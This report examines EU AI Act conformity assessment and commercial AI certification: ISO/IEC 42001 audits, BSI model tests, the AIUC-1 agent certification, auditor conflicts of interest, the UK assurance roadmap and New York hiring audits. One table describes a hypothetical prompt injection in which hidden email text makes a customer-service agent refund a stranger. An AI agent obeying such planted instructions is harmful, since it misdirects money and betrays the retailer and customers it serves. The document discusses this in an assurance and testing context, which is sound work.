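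Even so, EN 18286 took more than seven months to get from the start of public comment on 30 October 2025 to the end of its approval vote, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates to 11 June 2026. At that pace, a draft that opened for comment in April 2027 would finish its vote around November, just before the first high-risk duties apply.

### Procedures without pass marks

EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company manages its work but not for how accurate its product must be, so a company could follow the standard carefully and still sell a tool that ranks applicants badly.

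Requiring a test is not enough if the standard lets the maker choose the test's size and pass mark. Suppose a maker runs applications from 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women through its hiring tool, which shortlists 80% of each group. The margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points, so the tool could still favour men by that much. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 3,070 people in each group.

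CEN-CENELEC's descriptions of EN 18286 suggest that other standards can deal with accuracy, since this one applies to every sector and belongs to a wider suite. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says the standard turns legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified" and that the consumer group ANEC contributed to it. A single pass mark for hiring and border control would also make little sense, because their errors do different kinds of harm.

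This argument defends a management standard well, but it is weaker for the coming standards on accuracy and robustness. Those could at least specify how to measure errors and how many cases to test, even if they left the pass mark to be set for each use. The Act requires makers to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions, but buyers can compare the figures only if makers measure accuracy in the same way.

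### Notified bodies

An accredited certifier becomes a notified body only after a national authority designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states. *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a body may carry out third-party assessments under the Act only after this step.

DEKRA, a testing company, announced in March 2026 that it was the first to gain accreditation for biometric systems under the Act (*Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI*, 2026). The Dutch accreditation council accredited it for remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and software that categorises people by physical or behavioural traits. The announcement does not mention designation, and it is unclear how many bodies, if any, member states have designated under the Act.

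Each designation will cover particular uses and technologies. The Omnibus created codes for these, including codes for remote biometric identification, systems that process images and video, and generative AI. A body assessing the border camera would probably need the first two. Hiring has no code because no notified body assesses hiring tools.

The number of notified bodies matters most for regulated products. In October 2025, *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reported a warning from the association of medical-device notified bodies that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act. The Omnibus temporarily lets bodies already designated under some product laws assess compliance with the AI requirements too, if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The law's preamble limits this power to 18 months, so it would end about six months before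 the duties for AI in products begin.

### When a change needs a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after sale that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Using a hiring tool to decide whom to dismiss would probably count, but fixing a spelling mistake on a screen would not.

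If a system keeps learning in use, the maker can describe future changes in the technical documentation at the first assessment, and these changes then do not count as substantial modifications. For example, if the border system learns from officers' corrections, the maker could specify that each new version must pass a fixed test before use, with limits on false and missed matches, and that the system otherwise returns to the previous version.

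This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the FDA authorises each plan. Under the AI Act, an outsider sees the plan only if one assesses the system. The hiring tool's maker writes its own plan, decides whether a change fits it and carries out any new assessment itself.

A new foundation model from a supplier is harder to judge. Suppose the hiring tool chooses 100 people from the same 500 test applications before and after the update, and only 70 are chosen both times. That change alone does not show whether the tool has become less accurate or more biased. The maker has to repeat its tests to find out whether the update affects compliance, and the Act does not specify how large a difference counts.

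The Act requires the maker and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. The agreement could include notice of updates and time to test them. The Omnibus allows fines for suppliers that break this rule. Companies that publish free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the components are general-purpose AI models.

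An employer can also become the provider unintentionally. If it sets up a general chatbot to screen job applicants, it changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer may have little means of meeting its duties.

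### Arguments over the delay

The Omnibus gave makers of systems for listed uses 16 more months to comply, until 2 December 2027, and makers of AI in regulated products 12 more months, until 2 August 2028. The EU says the standards and the national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Germany's upper house of parliament, for example, cleared the country's implementing law only in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*.

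There is a practical case for waiting. Without standards, companies would have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means and might have to redo the work later. Makers of biometric systems would also need notified bodies that might not exist.

But employers, police and border authorities already use such systems, and the people they assess have to wait longer for the Act's protection. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, makers will face the same problem in 2027. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation and says the separate treatment of machinery followed lobbying by Germany's chancellor. Disagreement over regulated products had delayed the deal, which was expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

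The delay will have effects beyond the new dates, because the duties do not apply to most systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives makers a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would trigger the requirements. They may not be able to avoid such changes for long if the tool depends on a foundation model that its supplier retires. For systems intended for public authorities, such as the border camera, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

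## Commercial certificates for AI systems and the firms that issue them

The EU's requirements for high-risk AI will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most makers will then assess their own systems. Companies that buy AI want outside evidence sooner. A retailer choosing a customer-service agent, for example, may ask the seller how the agent protects customers' data and who has checked. Sellers can offer several kinds of certificate or test report, which differ more than a buyer would expect from their names.

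### Certifying the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI. To meet it, an organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems, sets objectives, chooses controls and lists them in a statement of applicability.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers that audit these organisations. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation board, lists these rules alongside the general rules for management-system certificates. The auditors first read the organisation's documents. They then interview staff, watch people work and examine records to check whether the organisation follows its own procedures. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. Auditors return for a smaller audit in each of the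 next two years and repeat the full audit in the third.

The organisation receives a certificate and a report, which the certifier must keep confidential. Anyone can normally ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the organisation to label its products, because the audit covers only the management system.

A certified organisation must promptly tell its certifier about major changes to its management system. Switching to a new foundation model may not count as a major change if the organisation followed its usual procedure for changing models. The auditors could examine the switch at their next visit, but the certificate would remain valid in the meantime.

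### Measuring what the system does

In October 2026, BSI launched assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, language models and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* is for companies that have adapted a language model to their own needs. BSI tests the adapted model's outputs against "defined, measurable criteria" in realistic uses. For example, a criterion for a shop's AI agent might be that at least 95% of its answers about refunds are correct.

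BSI's *AI Performance Assessment*, a related service for AI models and datasets, covers data quality, accuracy, bias and robustness. Corsight was the first biometrics company to complete a BSI evaluation of this type. The National Physical Laboratory has also tested the company's live face recognition. Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI's AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation* lists the international documents on which the BSI evaluation is based. They include technical reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks, and a standard on medical modelling for 3D printing, so BSI seems to have borrowed some methods from other fields. Technical reports describe methods but do not set requirements, so they do not provide a pass mark.

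The client learns how one version of its system performed on the chosen criteria, but other people may learn only what the client announces. When the model changes, someone has to pay for a new test.

### Certifying an agent

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents that combines an audit with technical testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society.

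The agent's seller chooses an auditor accredited by AIUC. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, the auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs. AIUC itself runs the technical tests, which include thousands of prompts designed to make the agent misbehave.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells AI customer-service agents, says certification takes about four to ten weeks. The agent's seller receives a certificate, an audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website. The certificate lasts 12 months, as long as AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. AIUC also revises its requirements every quarter, so two agents with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different versions of the requirements.

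In October 2026 AIUC joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes a combined offering of AIUC-1 and SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used form of report on a service company's controls. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Both "comprehensive" and "independent" are open to dispute. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the seller decides which agents, tools and data the certificate covers.

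| | ISO/IEC 42001 | BSI's language-model test | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages AI | The outputs of an adapted model | The controls and behaviour of an agent |
| Assessor | A certifier | BSI | An auditor accredited by AIUC, and AIUC itself |
| Frequency | Yearly, with a full audit every third year | When the client orders a test | Yearly audit, with tests at least every three months |
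| Client receives | Certificate and report | Test results | Certificate, report with test results, and badge |
| Others can see | The certificate's status and scope | What the client announces | The badge, and the report if the seller shares it |
| After a model change | The certificate normally stays valid | The results describe the old version | The next round of tests should include the new model |

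### One customer-service agent

Suppose a software company sells retailers an agent that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. The agent runs on a supplier's foundation model and handles 50,000 conversations a month. The table shows how each kind of assessment might deal with four faults.

| Fault | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Performance test | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody investigates complaints about the agent | Should find it | Would miss it | Could find it in the audit |
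| The agent often gives Polish speakers the wrong refund deadline | Would probably miss it | Could find it if the test includes enough Polish | Could find it if the tests include Polish |
| Hidden text in an email makes the agent refund a stranger | Could find that nobody has assessed the risk | Would miss it unless the criteria include attacks | Has a good chance of finding it |
| A new model pays refunds it should refuse | Could find that nobody tests new models | Would miss it if the test came first | Could find it at the next round of tests |

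An agent can pass a performance test even when the test includes cases of the second fault. If the agent is wrong in 3% of English conversations and 8% of Polish ones, a test with 900 English and 100 Polish conversations would produce about 35 errors. The agent would be right 96.5% of the time and would meet a 95% pass mark, unless the criteria set a separate mark for each language.

Frequent testing helps with the fourth fault. If the new model wrongly pays a refund in one conversation in 500, it will make about 100 bad payments a month, and about 300 before AIUC's next round of tests if that is three months away. A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would have an 86% chance of including at least one bad payment. Thousands of attacks might not reveal the fault, because a customer who is merely mistaken about the rules behaves differently from an attacker.

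Zeltser advises buyers to look for both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, because the first covers the organisation and the second covers the agent. Corsight holds both a BSI performance assessment and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*. Several certificates can still leave a gap if their scopes differ. For example, a software company could get a certificate for a version of its agent that only answers questions, then sell a version that issues refunds. Zeltser recommends checking which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered.

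### Who pays, and what else the assessor sells

In all three cases, the assessor's income comes from the company it assesses. ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to limit the pressure this creates. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, data protection, information security or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits. Its auditors may point out a weakness but may not recommend a particular solution.

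Certifiers may check whether a client is ready for the audit. BSI, for example, sells a pre-certification assessment. The assessor may point out that the client has no procedure for changing models but may not draft one, because that would be consulting and the certifier would then be auditing its own work.

AIUC combines many more roles. It writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a security industry body that helped develop AIUC-1, says AIUC's team also looks for gaps in clients' controls and helps fix them. ISO/IEC 42006 would prohibit a certifier from giving much of this help. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

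AIUC's founders reply that the insurance makes them careful, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with one of the founders and an auditor, says AIUC arranges the cover through Lloyd's of London, an insurance market.

The argument has some force, but the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If passing a weak agent added £2,000 a year to AIUC's expected losses but brought in £10,000 in fees and premiums, AIUC would still gain from passing it. An insurer also pays only for losses that lead to claims. If an agent wrongly refused £40 refunds to 5,000 customers, they would lose £200,000 in total, but few might think £40 worth claiming.

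The choice of auditor creates another conflict of interest. Companies may prefer an auditor who promises to be quick and easy, and auditors want repeat business. The AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, has reported accountants' warnings that a push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA now has to prevent the same problem with the combined certificate.

### What auditors can see

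An auditor who sees only policies and an agent's replies can draw fewer conclusions than one who can examine the agent's code, logs and past failures. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier must ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit the management system properly without it, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. The certifier therefore decides how much access is enough, even though it loses the fee if it refuses the job.

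Some information is beyond the client's control. The company selling the refund agent can show an auditor its prompts and logs, but not the training data of its supplier's foundation model.

Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale that would state how much assurance an audit provides. They designed it for the companies that develop the most capable models. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

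- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems.
- AAL-2 and AAL-3 require progressively deeper access and rely less on the company's own statements.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits.

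The same idea would be useful for commercial certificates, because a badge that looks the same for every audit does not show how much the auditor saw. A report on the refund agent could state that the auditor spent two weeks on the work, chose its own sample of logs and had no access to the foundation model. The buyer would then know that the auditor could confirm what the agent did in the sampled conversations but could not rule out that the model had seen the test questions in training.

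### Competence and accreditation

ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to have an education equivalent to university level, four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's technology and industry. For up to two years after the standard's publication in 2025, people can use experience of information-security audits instead of AI audits to qualify as team leaders.

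These are sensible requirements for someone checking whether a company follows its procedures. But an auditor who has worked with AI for a year may still be unable to tell whether 1,000 test conversations were representative, or whether the model that graded them was reliable.

National accreditation bodies check some certifiers against the rules. BSI was the first to gain accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from both UKAS, the British accreditation body, and its Dutch counterpart, and has since gained it from an American body. BSI mentions all three accreditations on its pages for the language-model test and for its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, which covers BSI's part of the AIUC-1 audit. But accreditation to certify management systems is not evidence that a firm can measure a language model's accuracy.

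AIUC accredits its own auditors, so no outside body vouches for its choices. Its auditors include Schellman, BSI and Sensiba, which has been a full rather than provisional assessor since November 2026 (Sensiba, 2026). AIUC has good reason to want competent auditors, but it also needs enough of them to sell its certificate widely.

Demand for auditors is also growing among the largest companies. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six large American companies had agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

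### The British roadmap

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) sets out a plan to make assurance firms more reliable. It counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which employed about 12,500 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to AI adoption, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

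These figures include much more than independent checking. The government says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that AI developers supply many of the services, which raises doubts about independence.

The roadmap identifies four obstacles:

- **Quality.** Buyers cannot easily judge assurance services, and the technical standards are unfinished.
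- **Skills.** Firms struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and auditing. Many train their own staff.
- **Access to information.** Companies withhold data to protect trade secrets, or do not know what an assessor needs.
- **Innovation.** New AI abilities need new tests, but there is little funding or shared research for developing them.

The government considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance. The first was to certify or register individual professionals, as other professions do. The second was to certify the methods that assurance firms use, such as a procedure for testing bias. The third was to accredit the firms themselves.

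It preferred the first for the near term. It objected to the other two mainly because they depend on technical standards, which are still few and new. Certifying a method too early could also give the impression that experts agree on it when they don't, and make the method harder to improve. Small firms might be unable to afford certification. The government notes that security certification under the Common Criteria takes six months to a year on average.

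These are good reasons to be cautious about certifying methods, but weaker reasons to certify individuals first, because a well-qualified auditor still needs access to the system and an employer willing to report bad results. Professional qualifications also require some agreement on what counts as good work. Singapore has begun accrediting testing firms, although its standards are also new.

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to develop the profession. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, its founding members are BCS (the professional body for computing, which leads it), BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The consortium has a year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need. In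 the same announcement, an executive at the trade body techUK says the market could grow sixfold in a decade, much less than the roughly 19-fold growth in the government's figures.

The three pieces of work were under way by September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on*. The roadmap also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026.

Some of the organizations calling for higher standards would profit from them. In National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers*, BSI warns about unchecked firms entering the market and offers its standard as a remedy. BSI sells copies of that standard, as well as certificates and tests, and is now helping to define the skills its competitors will need. Its long experience makes it an obvious choice for this work, but buyers and people affected by AI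 also need a say.

### Hiring audits in New York

A 2021 New York City law, enforced since July 2023, requires independent audits of automated tools that employers use to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. The audit must take place within the year before the tool is used. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group and divides each rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

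For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required information and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because some may not have used such tools. Employers can also decide that their software does not influence decisions enough to count, and outsiders cannot check this, so the researchers could not determine how many employers complied.

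For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors and their clients had to decide for themselves.

Enforcement did not make up for the unclear rules. New York City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases (*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, 2025).

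These findings mainly concern weak rules and enforcement, not dishonest auditors. The rules for a customer-service certificate are similarly weak if they let the seller choose which version of its agent is covered.

### A valid certificate for a fraudulent product

An experienced firm can miss a serious fault even when certification is mandatory. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a valid European certificate. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a different company from TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo.

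According to the judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined its business records or had the implants inspected. The EU's Court of Justice decided that certifiers had no general duty to make such checks, though they had to investigate if they saw evidence of a problem.

Most companies do not deceive their certifiers as PIP did, but an audit of an AI company could fail in the same way if the auditors announced every visit, read the documents they were offered and never tested the product. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers allow unannounced audits, for example to investigate a complaint, but do not require them as a routine.

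### Possible remedies

AIUC now chooses the auditors for AIUC-1. Accreditation by a body with no stake in the certificate would help, because that body could remove incompetent firms and enforce rules against consulting. But accredited firms would still depend on their clients for income, and PIP's certifier missed the company's fraud despite having official approval.

Public reports would let buyers and researchers compare results and notice when an auditor never fails anyone. Companies object that reports can expose trade secrets or help attackers. Singapore's pilot attracted participants partly by keeping scores confidential, so compulsory publication might reduce voluntary testing. A shorter public record could avoid most of these problems. It would list the version tested, the date, the number and type of tests, the share the system failed, and what the auditor could not see.

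A third party could also choose and pay the auditor. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

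The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payments. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than chatbot measurements, because the regulator has already specified the limit and the instrument. For AI agents, people would first have to agree on the tests. Companies may also object to showing their code to an auditor they did not choose. The British financial regulator's live testing avoids part of the problem, because every participating firm works with the same tester.

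A final remedy is to make auditors pay for the harm that careless work allows. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or similar cover in proportion to the client's turnover, but this does not extend to liability for the client's products. A customer who lost money because of a certified company's AI agent might therefore have no claim on the certifier. In the PIP case, the EU court left liability to national law, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

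Greater liability would give auditors a reason to be more thorough, but it could also lead them to narrow the scope of their reports or refuse the riskiest clients. Large firms could absorb a claim that would bankrupt a small specialist, even if the specialist was better at testing language models. Courts would also need a standard of reasonable care, and the profession has not yet agreed on one for many tests of AI agents.
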